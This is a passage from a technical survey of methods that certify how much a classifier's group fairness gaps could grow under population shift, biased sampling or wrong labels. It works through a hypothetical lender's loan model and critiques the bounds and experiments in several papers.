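The lender's largest error rate is 0.25, so if only proportions change, the result guarantees a gap of at most 0.25. The true gap is far smaller, because with equal base rates it can't exceed the equalized odds gap of 0.05. The proof allows for one group having all the errors and the other none. A classifier with a 25% error rate in every category would have no gap, but its guarantee would still be 0.25.

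Sampling error raises the figure further. Kang and colleagues allow for it by applying Hoeffding's inequality to every category's error rate and share. For 95% confidence overall, the lender would have to replace the 0.25, which comes from only 800 people, with 0.31.

A worse problem when everything may change is that the theorem requires an error limit in every category, whereas the certificate limits only the average. Suppose the common base rate is 0.47 and group B is 18% of applicants. Within group B, the good borrowers whom the classifier rejects have become more common, so the true positive rate is 0.30 instead of 0.75. This population is within a Hellinger distance of 0.1 of the lender's, and its average error rate is 0.24, only a little higher than today's 0.204. But the equal opportunity gap is 0.50 and the demographic parity gap is 0.235. The average changes little because so few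 applicants are in the affected category.

An auditor who wants to use Hellinger distance would do better to bound the acceptance rates directly, with a separate radius for each group. The formula for error rates works for the share of any yes-or-no outcome, and changing its plus sign to a minus gives the lowest possible share. At a radius of 0.035 in each group, group A's acceptance rate can rise to 0.549 and group B's can fall to 0.372, so the gap is at most 0.178. This is almost the same as the covariate shift bound at $V = 0.01$ because the two worst cases are nearly the same population.

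### How tight the loss certificates were

Kang and colleagues tested their certificates on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, health insurance claims, law school applications and crime rates in US communities. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units on each dataset. They generated 30,000 random populations with equal base rates and compared the network's loss on each population with the certificate.

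When only proportions changed, the worst of the random populations usually came close to the certificate, which confirms that the bound is tight. This test is fairly easy because only two proportions vary, and 30,000 draws cover the possibilities well.

For the general case, Kang and colleagues used the mixtures with new kinds of people described earlier, and the certificates exceeded the observed losses by a wider margin. They attribute this to the theorem they use inside each category. But that theorem is exact for error rates, so the gap there more likely arises because random mixing almost never produces the worst population, which would have to contain many people the classifier misclassifies.

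They also compared the network trained on Adult with a hypothetical fair model that has the network's overall error rate, 0.148, in every category. The last row of the table shows the result of applying the single-category formula to the whole population at once.

| Radius | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only proportions change: trained network | 0.182 | 0.243 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.397 |
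| Only proportions change: fair model | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Everything may change: trained network | 0.274 | 0.414 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.828 |
| Everything may change: fair model | 0.266 | 0.407 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.824 |
| Everything may change: single formula | 0.261 | 0.394 | 0.537 | 0.679 | 0.808 |

When only the proportions may change, the certificate clearly separates the two models, and the gap widens as the radius grows. It therefore measures one aspect of fairness, which is how unevenly the errors fall on the four categories. When everything may change, their bounds differ by less than 0.01 at every radius, so a regulator who saw only those figures could hardly tell a biased model from a perfectly fair one.

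The last row is less favorable to the method. The single formula covers all populations in the ball, not just those with equal base rates, so its worst case should be at least as high as the certificate. Instead, it is lower at every radius, probably because of the pessimistic rounding in the grid and perhaps also an allowance for sampling error. The formula therefore gave a stronger guarantee here with one line of arithmetic than the method did with thousands of convex programs.

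### The comparison with an earlier robustness bound

No earlier certificate of this kind existed, so Kang and colleagues compared theirs with WRM, a bound on worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball that Sinha, Namkoong and others published in 2017. WRM has no condition on base rates. It requires a smooth model and loss, so they tested on a tiny network and artificial data made up of two round clusters of points in the plane.

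The comparison put the bounds on one scale by using shifts that move every point by the same vector $\delta$. For these shifts, the Wasserstein distance is the length of $\delta$, and the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}$. The new certificate was much lower than WRM's and stayed informative at large distances. At very small distances it didn't exist, because no population with equal base rates was close enough.

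The experiment shows less than it seems to. The conversion is correct for shifts that move everyone equally, but the two balls also contain many other populations, which differ between them. The new certificate also covers only populations with equal base rates, which would lower the worst case even if the method of calculation were no better. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from any improvement in the method.

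### Asking about particular reweightings

Each of these methods returns one number for a whole set. Cherian and Candès give a separate confidence bound for each reweighting, and the auditor can decide which ones to ask about after seeing the data. Their subgroup bootstrap in effect gives a subgroup's members a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and here any non-negative function $h(x)$ can take the place of those weights. The disparity under the reweighting is

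$$\epsilon(h) = \frac{E[(L - \theta)\,h(X)]}{E[h(X)]}$$

where $L$ and $\theta$ are the averaged quantity and the target, as in the subgroup audits.

The subgroup method works unchanged for a finite list of reweightings, which is the simplest case. It also works for infinite collections whose complexity is limited in the sense of having finite VC dimension. One example is the set of all bounded weight functions that only rise or only fall with a single feature. This set would cover an economy in which higher incomes become steadily more common, at any pace.

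The richest collection is the set of non-negative functions in the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. In practice, these are smooth functions made by adding weighted bell-shaped bumps, with a limit on the overall size of the sum. They can approximate any smooth change in the mix of features. They can also approximate a subgroup by being close to 1 inside it and falling off quickly outside.

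For this collection the lower bound is

$$\epsilon_{lb}(h) = \hat\epsilon(h) - \frac{t^*}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(x_i)\right)^2}$$

where $\hat\epsilon(h)$ is the estimate from the reweighted records and $t^*$ comes from the bootstrap. In principle, each bootstrap sample requires a search over infinitely many weight functions. Cherian and Candès show that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix gives a safe answer instead. Their theorem guarantees that in large samples the bounds for all the weight functions hold at the same time, with at least the chosen probability. An auditor can therefore try a hundred reweightings and report the worst without any correction for having searched.

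In simulations, the method was sometimes conservative in small samples. Another test applied it to a model that predicts a range for each outcome, which should contain the outcome 90% of the time. For a reweighting that approximated a union of three separate intervals, 1,000 records were enough to guarantee that the ranges contained the outcome at least 84.0% of the time.

The margin grows as the reweighting becomes more concentrated. With the usual bell-shaped bumps, $h$ never exceeds 1. If $h$ averages 0.5 over the records, the margin is $4t^*$, and if it averages 0.1, the margin is $100t^*$. The rescaling that fixed a similar problem for subgroups takes too much computation here, so the method suits broad changes in the population better than narrow ones.

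The lender would run the procedure once per group, to get an upper bound on one acceptance rate and a lower bound on the other, each with half the error probability. This lets the lender ask about changes it considers realistic. For the fall in the urban share to 50%, the estimated gap was 0.109, whereas a limit on the variance alone allowed a gap of 0.558. But the procedure has no radius, so it gives no guarantee about reweightings outside the collection.

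## Bounds when people's features can move

Suppose every applicant earns $300 less next year. This changes applicants' features rather than the mix of applicants, so a limit on reweighting describes it badly. But the change is small in Wasserstein distance, and Ehyaei and colleagues compute the worst-case disparity over all populations within a stated Wasserstein distance of the audit data. For each person, their method needs the distance to the nearest features that would reverse the decision. An audit trail doesn't contain this distance, so the auditor needs access to the model.

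### What may move and what may not

The classifier computes a score from a person's features and accepts everyone whose score is at least zero. The decision boundary is the set of features with a score of exactly zero. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the score varies smoothly with the features and that the probability of a person being on the boundary is zero. They compare people who share a group $a$ and a label $y$ using a distance $d(x,x')$ between their features $x$ and $x'$, such as Euclidean distance.

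The most important assumption is that people with different groups or labels are infinitely far apart. This fixes the number of people in each combination of group and label, which makes the mathematics much easier. The lender always has 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, so each accepted member of A adds 1/8,000 to the gap and each accepted member of B subtracts 1/2,000. The gap is therefore a sum over people, and we can look for the worst case one person at a time.

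This assumption restricts what a certificate for the equal opportunity gap covers. A borrower labeled "would repay" keeps that label in every covered population, even after losing a job. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) gives an example with a finite transport cost for changing a label. An auditor who adopted it could not use the formulas below, because the denominator of the true positive rate, the number of people who would repay, could then change.

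The worst-case demographic parity gap is the same whether labels are fixed or can change freely, because the gap depends only on group and decision. A lender whose rules limit this gap can therefore leave the label out of the distance. The certificate then also covers changes in base rates, as long as the features move no further than the radius allows.

### A price on movement

The ball contains infinitely many populations. Duality, a standard tool of optimization, replaces the search over them with a search for a single number $\lambda$:

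$$\sup_{Q:\,W_q(P,Q)\le\delta} E_Q[\psi] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\delta^q + E_P\left[\sup_{x'} \big(\psi(x',a,y) - \lambda\, d(x,x')^q\big)\right] \right\}$$

Here $P$ is the original population, $\delta$ is the radius, and $q$ is the exponent written as $k$ in the definition of the Wasserstein distance. $\psi$ is a person's contribution to the gap, which is $1/p_A$ for an accepted member of A, $-1/p_B$ for an accepted member of B, and 0 for anyone rejected, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population.

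We can think of $\lambda$ as a penalty per unit of movement. Each person moves if doing so would widen the gap by more than the penalty, and there is no separate limit on total movement. If $\lambda$ is too low, people move more than the radius allows, and if it is too high, they move less. At the right $\lambda$ they use exactly the allowed movement, and the formula gives the worst-case gap. Any other $\lambda$ gives a number at least as high, so an error in the search for $\lambda$ can make the certified bound too high but never invalid.

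Group A's lead can grow only if rejected members of A become accepted or accepted members of B become rejected. A move that stops short of the boundary uses distance without changing a decision, and a move far beyond it uses more distance than needed. The worst case therefore either leaves a person in place or moves them just across the boundary at the nearest point. Moving people who are far from the boundary takes too much distance, so the certificate depends on those near it.

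### When nobody may move more than the radius

The simplest case is $q = \infty$, where no one's features may move by more than $\delta$. Everyone within reach of the boundary can cross it, so

$$\text{worst gap} = F(P) + r_A(\delta) + s_B(\delta)$$

where $F(P)$ is today's gap, $r_A(\delta)$ is the share of group A that is rejected and within $\delta$ of the boundary, and $s_B(\delta)$ is the share of group B that is accepted and within $\delta$ of it. Suppose that at a radius of 0.1 these shares are 4% and 6%. The lender's worst gap is then 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, well over its limit of 0.12.

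The auditor must also check the opposite direction, because a shift could favour group B. If the same shares lie on the other side of the boundary (4% of A accepted and 6% of B rejected, all within 0.1), the gap can fall by 0.10, to −0.02. This gap is smaller in absolute value than 0.18, so the certificate stays at 0.18.

The gap reaches 0.18 only if group A's applicants near the boundary improve while group B's get worse. If a recession pushed every applicant down by the full 0.1, the acceptance rates would fall to 0.46 and 0.36, and the gap would be only 0.10.

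The same formula works for the equal opportunity gap if we count only people who would repay. If 3% of A's repayers are rejected but within the radius of the decision boundary, and 5% of B's repayers are accepted but within that radius, the gap can rise from 0.05 to 0.13.

Ehyaei and colleagues also offer a simplified condition. The worst gap is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{P(\text{distance to the boundary} < \delta)}{\min(p_A, p_B)} + |F(P)| \le \varepsilon$$

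The numerator is the share of all people in a band covering both sides of the boundary. For the lender it is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.088. Dividing by group B's share of 0.2 gives 0.44, and adding today's gap gives 0.52, almost three times the true worst case.

The condition is this loose for two reasons. It counts people on both sides of the boundary, though only one side in each group can widen the gap. It also divides everyone by the smaller group's share, so each member of A counts four times too much. Counting only the relevant sides would lower the bound to 0.30, and also dividing each group by its own share would give the exact 0.18. An auditor who can find the people in the band can also sort them by group and decision, and so has little reason to use the simplified version.

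Ehyaei and colleagues conclude from this condition that certification becomes much harder when the minority is small. When nobody may move more than the radius, their conclusion is an artefact of the simplification, because the exact formula doesn't contain the groups' shares. If group B were 2% of applicants instead of 20%, the exact bound would still be 0.18, but the simplified bound would be 4.12, even though no gap can exceed 1.

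### When only the average movement is limited

If $q$ is finite, a few people may move a long way as long as the others stay put. On a sample of $N$ records, the largest possible rise in the gap is

$$\max_{0 \le \xi_i \le 1} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \omega_i\, \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i^q\, \xi_i \le \delta^q$$

where $d_i$ is person $i$'s distance to the boundary and $\xi_i$ is the fraction of record $i$ that moves. The value $\omega_i$ is $1/p_A$ for a rejected member of A, $1/p_B$ for an accepted member of B, and zero for everyone else.

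This is the continuous knapsack problem, where the task is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items, which may be cut into pieces. The best strategy is the greedy one of taking the items with the highest value per unit of capacity first. The DRUNE algorithm (Distributionally Robust Unfairness Estimator) of Ehyaei and colleagues applies this strategy. It computes each person's distance to the boundary, sorts people by $\omega_i / d_i^q$, and moves them in that order until the allowed movement is used up.

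Suppose, for example, that the population is ten people. The classifier accepts four of the six people in group A and two of the four in group B, so the gap in acceptance rates is about 0.167. Let $q = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which allows a total movement of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

| Person | Distance to boundary | Rise in gap if moved | Rise per unit of distance | Fraction moved | Movement used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
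| Rejected A | 0.1 | 0.167 | 1.67 | all | 0.1 |
| Accepted B | 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.25 | all | 0.2 |
| Accepted B | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Rejected A | 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.42 | none | 0 |

The gap rises by 0.167 + 0.250 + 0.100 = 0.517, to 0.683. Moving 40% of a record makes sense because each record represents many people in the population. If only whole records could move, the rise would be 0.417. DRUNE moves the B member at 0.5 before the A member at 0.4 because B is the smaller group, so each of its members has more effect on the gap.

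The dual formula gives the same answer. At $\lambda = 5$, the gain from moving the accepted B at distance 0.5 exactly equals the penalty for the move, and the formula gives a rise of 0.517. Setting $\lambda$ to 4 gives 0.553 and setting it to 6 gives 0.537. Both are valid upper bounds, but higher than necessary.

The rise depends strongly on the exponent. With the same radius and $q = 2$, it is only 0.260 because long moves are penalized more heavily. With $q = \infty$, it is zero because nobody lies within 0.05 of the boundary. At $q = 1$, a radius of 0.12 is enough to move all four people, and the bound reaches 1.

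The same list also gives the tipping point. If the limit for these ten people were 0.30, moving 80% of the nearest A would reach it. That is a total movement of 0.08, so the tipping point is 0.008 per person. Ehyaei and colleagues prove an equivalent form of their condition that gives the tipping point directly.

### Finding the distance to the boundary

Sorting takes almost no time, so the difficulty is computing the distances. For a linear classifier, the distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For a curved boundary, DRUNE uses Newton's method to look for the nearest point with a score of zero. A second version computes distances on a grid covering the whole feature space, which is practical only with very few features.

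Newton's method needs derivatives of the score, so it doesn't apply to boosted decision trees, whose scores change in jumps. These models are a popular choice for data such as loan applications. Ehyaei and colleagues included them when measuring how much gaps vary between samples, but ran DRUNE only on logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks.

More seriously, Newton's method can stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one, which makes the computed distance too large and the bound too low. If the algorithm reported 0.4 instead of 0.2 for the nearer B in the example, the computed rise would fall from 0.517 to 0.417, and the certificate would be false.

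An auditor can avoid this by using a lower bound on each distance. If the score never changes by more than $M$ per unit of distance, a person with score $s$ is at least $|s|/M$ from the boundary. The resulting certificate is looser but still valid.

### How fast the bound grows

The growth of the bound depends on whether there is an empty margin around the boundary. Suppose no rejected member of A and no accepted member of B lies within a distance $m$ of it. Everyone who crosses must then move at least $m$, so

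$$\text{rise in gap} \le \frac{\delta^q}{\min(p_A, p_B)\, m^q}$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $q = 1$, the lender's gap rises by at most 50 times the radius, and the lender can tolerate an average movement of at least 0.0008. Ehyaei and colleagues allow a different margin for each group and give a lower bound that approaches the upper bound at small radii.

Real applicants usually lie right up to the boundary, and the first ones across then cost almost nothing. Here the rise grows like $\delta^{q/(q+1)}$, which is the square root of the radius for $q = 1$. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the shares of each group per unit of distance next to the boundary, on the side that matters, then for $q = 1$ and a small radius

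$$\text{rise in gap} \approx \sqrt{2\delta\left(\frac{g_A}{p_A} + \frac{g_B}{p_B}\right)}$$

Suppose the 4% of group A and 6% of group B within 0.1 of the boundary are evenly spread, so that $g_A = 0.4$ and $g_B = 0.6$. The lender's rise in disparity is then $\sqrt{7\delta}$. Cutting the radius to a quarter halves this rise. The table compares the lender's tipping points under three meanings of the radius.

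| What the radius limits | Growth of the bound | Lender's tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's movement ($q = \infty$) | $\delta$ | 0.04 |
| Root mean square movement ($q = 2$) | $\delta^{2/3}$ | 0.0026 |
| Average movement ($q = 1$) | $\delta^{1/2}$ | 0.00023 |

All three describe the same classifier and the same applicants, so a radius means little unless the certificate also states the exponent.

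At the tipping point for average movement, only about 46 members of group A and 69 members of group B have to cross the boundary. Group B accounts for most of the rise in disparity, although it has only a fifth of the people. Under a limit on average movement, a small minority does make certification harder. If group B were 2% of applicants, this tipping point would fall from 0.00023 to about 0.000026, because the whole movement allowance for 10,000 people could go to the 200 in group B. A separate radius for each group would prevent this.

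### Earlier tests based on the same distance

Statisticians had already used this kind of distance to test fairness. They measured how far the data are from the nearest population on which the classifier is exactly fair, and rejected fairness if that distance was too large to be due to chance. For the lender, if people are spread equally on both sides of the boundary, closing the gap of 0.08 takes an average movement of about 0.0009. Certification reverses the calculation by fixing the distance and looking for the largest gap within it.

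The jump from rejection to acceptance at the decision boundary made the first such test difficult. Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* by comparing predicted probabilities instead of decisions. They warn that a classifier that fails their test may still satisfy ordinary equal opportunity, and one that passes may not. Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021) used the exact criterion in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* and added a test of whether a classifier is fair up to a tolerance $\epsilon$. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict a number.

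All of these tests concern the population the data came from, so a lender that passes one has no guarantee for next year's applicants. DRUNE, like the test of Si and colleagues, uses the actual decisions.

### What the sample theorems prove

The lender computes its worst case from 10,000 records, but the certificate is supposed to hold for the population behind them. Ehyaei and colleagues give two results about the difference. Write $\hat P$ for the records, $B_\delta(\hat P)$ for the ball around them, and $F(Q)$ for the gap on population $Q$. Their finite-sample theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\sigma$ and for large enough $N$,

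$$\sup_{Q \in B_\delta(\hat P)} F(Q) \ge F(P)$$

The right-hand side is the gap on the original population, so the theorem guarantees only that the lender's bound covers today's true gap. Ehyaei and colleagues introduce it as a guarantee for the worst case under shifts, but it doesn't involve any shifted population.

Their second result, the excess bound, is

$$\sup_{Q \in B_\delta(\hat P)} F(Q) \le \sup_{Q \in B_{\delta+\alpha/\sqrt{N}}(P)} F(Q)$$

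This limits how pessimistic the sample-based bound can be. The paper uses it to recommend adding $\alpha/\sqrt N$ to the radius so that the sample's worst case covers the population's, but that would require an inequality in the other direction.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) prove an inequality of the needed kind in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*. For $q = 2$, the worst case within radius $\rho$ of the sample is an upper bound for every population whose squared distance from the true one is at most $\rho(\rho-\rho_n)$, where $\rho_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. However, their theorem requires twice differentiable functions, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions, which aren't continuous.

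Another method, valid for any classifier, is to add the distance between the sample and the population to the radius. With ten features, however, this distance shrinks only at the rate $N^{-1/10}$. For 10,000 records, $N^{-1/10}$ is about 0.4, before multiplying by an unknown constant, while the lender's largest tipping point is 0.04.

The constants are another obstacle. In the finite-sample theorem, $N$ must exceed both $\alpha^2/\delta^2$ and $16(\alpha+\beta)^2/\rho_0^2$. The number $\rho_0$ depends on the distances to the boundary in the true population, and $\beta$ resembles $\alpha$. For a single fixed classifier, $\alpha$ simplifies to

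$$\alpha = \frac{96\,(2\lambda_0 + 1)}{\lambda_0^2}\,\sqrt{2\ln(4/\sigma)}$$

For a family of classifiers, $\alpha$ is larger, and it grows as the radius shrinks. The paper proves that a positive $\lambda_0$ exists but gives no way to compute it. (Le and Malick can estimate their own constants for linear and logistic regression.) For a fixed classifier at 95% confidence, with $q = 1$ and a radius of 0.01, the theorem would require over 7 billion records if $\lambda_0$ were 1, and about 36 million if it were 10.

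For $q = 2$, the printed requirement is too weak. The proof uses a theorem by Le and Malick, who measure the radius in units of $d^q$, so a radius of 0.01 counts as only 0.0001. The theorem also needs continuous functions, so Ehyaei and colleagues replace the jump at the boundary with a steep ramp. They argue that this leaves the worst case unchanged, but with $q = 2$ it changes slightly, because stopping just short of the boundary reduces the movement by more than it lowers the ramp's value. A ramp of another shape would probably fix the argument.

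A lender with a fixed classifier can avoid most of these problems. The theorems cover every classifier in a family at once, which matters for training but not for an audit. When nobody may move more than the radius of 0.1, the worst gap is the share of group A who are accepted or within 0.1 of acceptance (54%) minus the share of group B who are accepted and at least 0.1 from rejection (36%), which is 0.18. The textbook formula for a difference between two proportions gives a margin of 0.024, so the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.204. This figure covers populations around the true one and involves no unknown constants.

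With a limit on average movement, the lender can choose the multiplier $\lambda$ on half of its records and apply it to the other half. Every $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, and for a fixed $\lambda$ the bound is an average over people, so it has an ordinary confidence interval. If we treat the groups' shares as known, the margin at the tipping point would be about 0.034 with the remaining 5,000 records.

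### The HELOC experiment

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the bound on the HELOC home equity credit data, comparing people above and below the median age. They drew 1,000 records, trained an SVM and computed three numbers: the gap on the sample, the worst case from DRUNE with radius $\delta = 0.01$ and $q = 2$, and the gap on the full dataset, which they treated as the truth. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the worst case was usually higher than the true gap. The appendix instead lists a radius of 0.001 and 1,000 runs. They show the result as a density plot and don't state how often the bound failed.

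The samples were drawn from the full dataset, so the experiment tests whether the bound protects against sampling error, not against a change in the population. An ordinary confidence interval also protects against sampling error, with a known failure rate, but the experiment doesn't compare the bound with one. A bound can also stay above the true value just by being very high, so the share of successes would need to be reported with the average size of the bound.

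The appendix contains no test on a changed population either. One of the paper's eight datasets, ACS Income, would have allowed such a test, because it comes from a US census survey that covers every state every year. The test could compute the bound in one state and compare it with the gap in another. *Retiring Adult* had already found large changes between states.

### Which distance, and in which units

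A radius means nothing until someone decides how far apart two people are. Is an extra $1,000 of income a bigger change than one missed payment? Suppose a lender accepts people whose income in thousands of dollars, minus ten times their number of missed payments, is at least 20. An applicant with $25,000 and one missed payment is five points short. The Euclidean distance to the boundary depends on the lender's choice of units:

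| How the distance treats the features | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| $1,000 counts as much as one missed payment | 0.50 |
| $10,000 counts as much as one missed payment | 0.35 |
| Missed payments can't change, and income counts in thousands | 5 |

A lender that wanted a low bound could choose units in which everyone is far from the boundary. The first row also relies on a person who could not exist, since the nearest point on the boundary has about half a missed payment. In DRUNE, the exponent $q$ also determines how differences in several features combine into one distance, so changing $q$ changes two things at once.

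For a linear classifier, new units change only the numbers on the radius axis, including the tipping point. The distance is the score divided by a constant, so new units multiply everyone's distance by the same factor. For a given exponent, DRUNE still moves people in the same order, and the curve keeps its shape. With a curved boundary, new units can also change who is closest.

Some researchers propose deriving the distance from a causal model. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, connect Wasserstein robustness with causal models and individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. In their later work, the ambiguity sets exclude people whose features contradict the causal structure. This answers the objection about impossible people, but only if the auditor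 has a causal model and can defend it, and the auditor must still choose the units.

For a single audit, measuring distance by the classifier's own score seems simpler. A person with a score of −5 is then five points from acceptance, whatever the units of income. The auditor needs only group, decision and score, so this works for boosted trees and doesn't require Newton's method. The lender can estimate a radius from how far each group's scores moved between past years. This takes far fewer records because it compares single numbers rather than ten features. But score points from different classifiers aren't comparable, so the lender couldn't use these tipping points to choose between its own classifier and a competitor's.

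## Bounds when the audit data are a biased sample

The bounds so far assume that the lender's 10,000 records accurately represent today's applicants. But some applicants may be missing from the records, and some of the recorded labels may be false. Collecting more records in the same way doesn't help, because the new ones have the same faults.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives well-known examples of label bias and selection bias. In the label bias example, a US health care algorithm used patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs, although less had historically been spent on black patients with the same needs. In the selection bias example, the Dutch tax administration picked childcare benefit recipients for fraud checks using data that relied heavily on citizens' tips, and people may have been quicker to report foreigners.

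### Missing applicants

Suppose the lender lost the records of 5% of its applicants when it changed computer systems, and nobody knows what decisions they got. If 5% of each group is missing, a group's true acceptance rate is 0.95 times the recorded rate plus 0.05 times the rate among the missing. In the worst case, the classifier accepted all the missing members of A and none of B's:

- group A: 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.525
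- group B: 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.399

The gap is then 0.126, and the lender fails. Its tipping point is a missing share of 4.3%.

The lender may not know that the loss was even. If 10,000 records are 95% of the applicants, the 526 missing people could all be members of B whom the classifier refused. It would then have accepted 840 of 2,526 members of B, which is 33%, and the gap would be about 0.168. The tipping point falls to 2.1% of applicants.

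An assumption about who is missing can lower these bounds. Favier and colleagues define selection bias so that a person's chance of being in the data depends only on group and label. The classifier would then have accepted missing repayers at the same rate as recorded ones in their group, which is 80% in A. With 5% of each group missing, the gap is at most 0.106, so the lender passes. The equalized odds gap stays at 0.05, because this kind of selection bias has the same form as label shift.

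### From a causal graph to a bound

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate such calculations for cases too complicated to do by hand. Their method needs only each person's group, label and decision, so an audit trail is enough. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the data became biased and chooses a parameter that limits the amount of bias, such as the share of people missing or the share of labels that are wrong. A computer then finds the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the data and these assumptions. Repeating this for several values of the parameter gives a curve like the ones for population shifts.

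When recorded labels may be wrong, the graph has an arrow from the true label to the recorded one. The group and the applicant's features may affect both labels and the decision. The auditor doesn't see the features, so a single hidden variable replaces them.

This hidden variable could take infinitely many values, but only a few differences between them matter. Once we fix a person's group and hidden value, the recorded label is a fixed function of the true label. With yes-or-no labels there are four such functions: the record copies the truth, reverses it, is always positive, or is always negative. The other variables also have finitely many possible functions. We can therefore describe a whole population by the share of people with each combination of functions. The data and the limit on damage become equations and inequalities in these shares, and the gap becomes a ratio of polynomials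 in them.

In the graph for missing people, the chance of being missing may depend on group, label and hidden features. The graph therefore allows any pattern of missing people, so the worst case for the lender is the 0.168 we found by hand. To get 0.126, the auditor must also assume that no more than 5% of either group is missing.

### Why the solver can stop early

The computation uses Autobounds, a program from *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023), because an ordinary solver can stop at a local maximum. If it stops at 0.15 when the true worst case is 0.168, the lender gets a false certificate.

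Autobounds also computes an upper bound on the worst-case gap. It divides the allowed populations into regions, and in each region it replaces the gap with a simpler function that is never lower than the gap and is easy to maximize. The largest of these maxima is the bound, because it can't be below the true worst case. Splitting the regions makes the simpler functions fit more closely, so the bound comes down over time. The program discards any region whose maximum is below a gap it has already found elsewhere.

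Suppose that after a minute the program has found a population with a gap of 0.15 and shown that none exceeds 0.19. The lender can stop there and report 0.19, which is too high but valid. The distance between the two numbers shows how much more computing could gain. (To allow for sampling error, Duarte and colleagues let the recorded proportions vary within a confidence region.)

Speed shouldn't be a problem for a basic audit. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) reports an Autobounds run that was cut off after 25 seconds, when the two sides had already met. According to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), computing time can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, but an audit with two groups, two labels and two decisions is small.

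### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can greatly change all the gaps except the demographic parity gap, which doesn't use labels. The next table gives the lender's worst cases, including the gap in positive predictive value (the share of accepted people who would repay).

| Fault in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.086 |
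| 5% of each group missing | 0.126 | 0.156 | 0.184 |
| 5% of all applicants missing, from any group | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.361 |
| 5% of labels wrong in each group | 0.08 | 0.222 | 0.305 |
| 5% of all labels wrong, in any group | 0.08 | 0.467 | 0.681 |

In the last row, 500 labels may be wrong. Group B has only 600 accepted people with a positive label, so most of those labels could be wrong. As with a Wasserstein radius, the auditor should set a separate limit for each group whenever the evidence allows.

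Fawkes and colleagues consider a third bias, which comes from a firm's other policies. If the lender charges group B higher interest, some people who would have repaid at a fair rate will default. Their labels are accurate, but the lender helped cause the defaults. If the fair rate could only help people repay, this bias affects the bound much as labels that are wrong in one direction do. If up to 5% of group B would repay only at the fair rate, the equal opportunity gap at that rate could be 0.133.

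### The COMPAS analysis and one missing arrow

The label in COMPAS is recorded reoffending, so people who reoffend without being caught are mislabelled. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived bounds for this case algebraically. They treated the labels of black defendants as correct and varied the number of hidden offences among white defendants. For some of these numbers, the true disparity could have the opposite sign to the measured one.

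Fawkes and colleagues recreated these results from the graph alone, and their computed bounds matched the algebraic ones at every point they checked. When they assumed that all the errors were false convictions instead of missed offences, the bounds had a quite different shape. In a separate version, they removed the arrow from the hidden features to the recorded label, which made the bounds on the false positive rate and positive predictive value much narrower and left no uncertainty about the false negative rate.

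The lender's file shows how one arrow can do this. Suppose that 100 members of group B would repay but have a negative label. If nothing else is known, the classifier could have refused all 100, and the true positive rate would then be 600/900 = 0.67 instead of the measured 0.75. Without the arrow, errors are equally common among accepted and refused repayers, so 75 of the 100 were accepted. The rate is then 675/900 = 0.75, and it would be the same for any number of errors.

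That assumption could easily be false. A borrower with irregular income may be more likely both to be refused and to have a muddled payment record. Autobounds reports an error if the assumptions contradict the data, but this one is consistent with the data. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few as possible and add others one at a time. The lender's certificate should then list the bound before and after each addition, so a reader can see which assumption makes the classifier pass.

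### How common and how damaging the biases are

Fawkes and colleagues looked for the three biases in what they describe as 14 benchmark datasets from fairness research, and report label bias in 69%, selection bias in 85%, policy bias in 85%, and all three in about 60%. These percentages fit 13 datasets rather than 14, and the appendix lists only 12, of which 8 have all three. The exact count matters less than the fact that the percentages reflect only whether a bias is present, not how large it is. For example, a bank's marketing data count as having selection bias because some customers didn't answer the phone.

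The sensitivity experiments are more informative. Fawkes and colleagues took a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult and allowed up to 5% wrong labels and up to 5% missing people. With both faults, the bound on the equalized odds gap reached the highest possible value. Part of the reason is probably the same as for the lender's group B. Women with high incomes make up under 4% of the records in Adult, so if the groups are women and men, a 5% allowance is enough to relabel them all.

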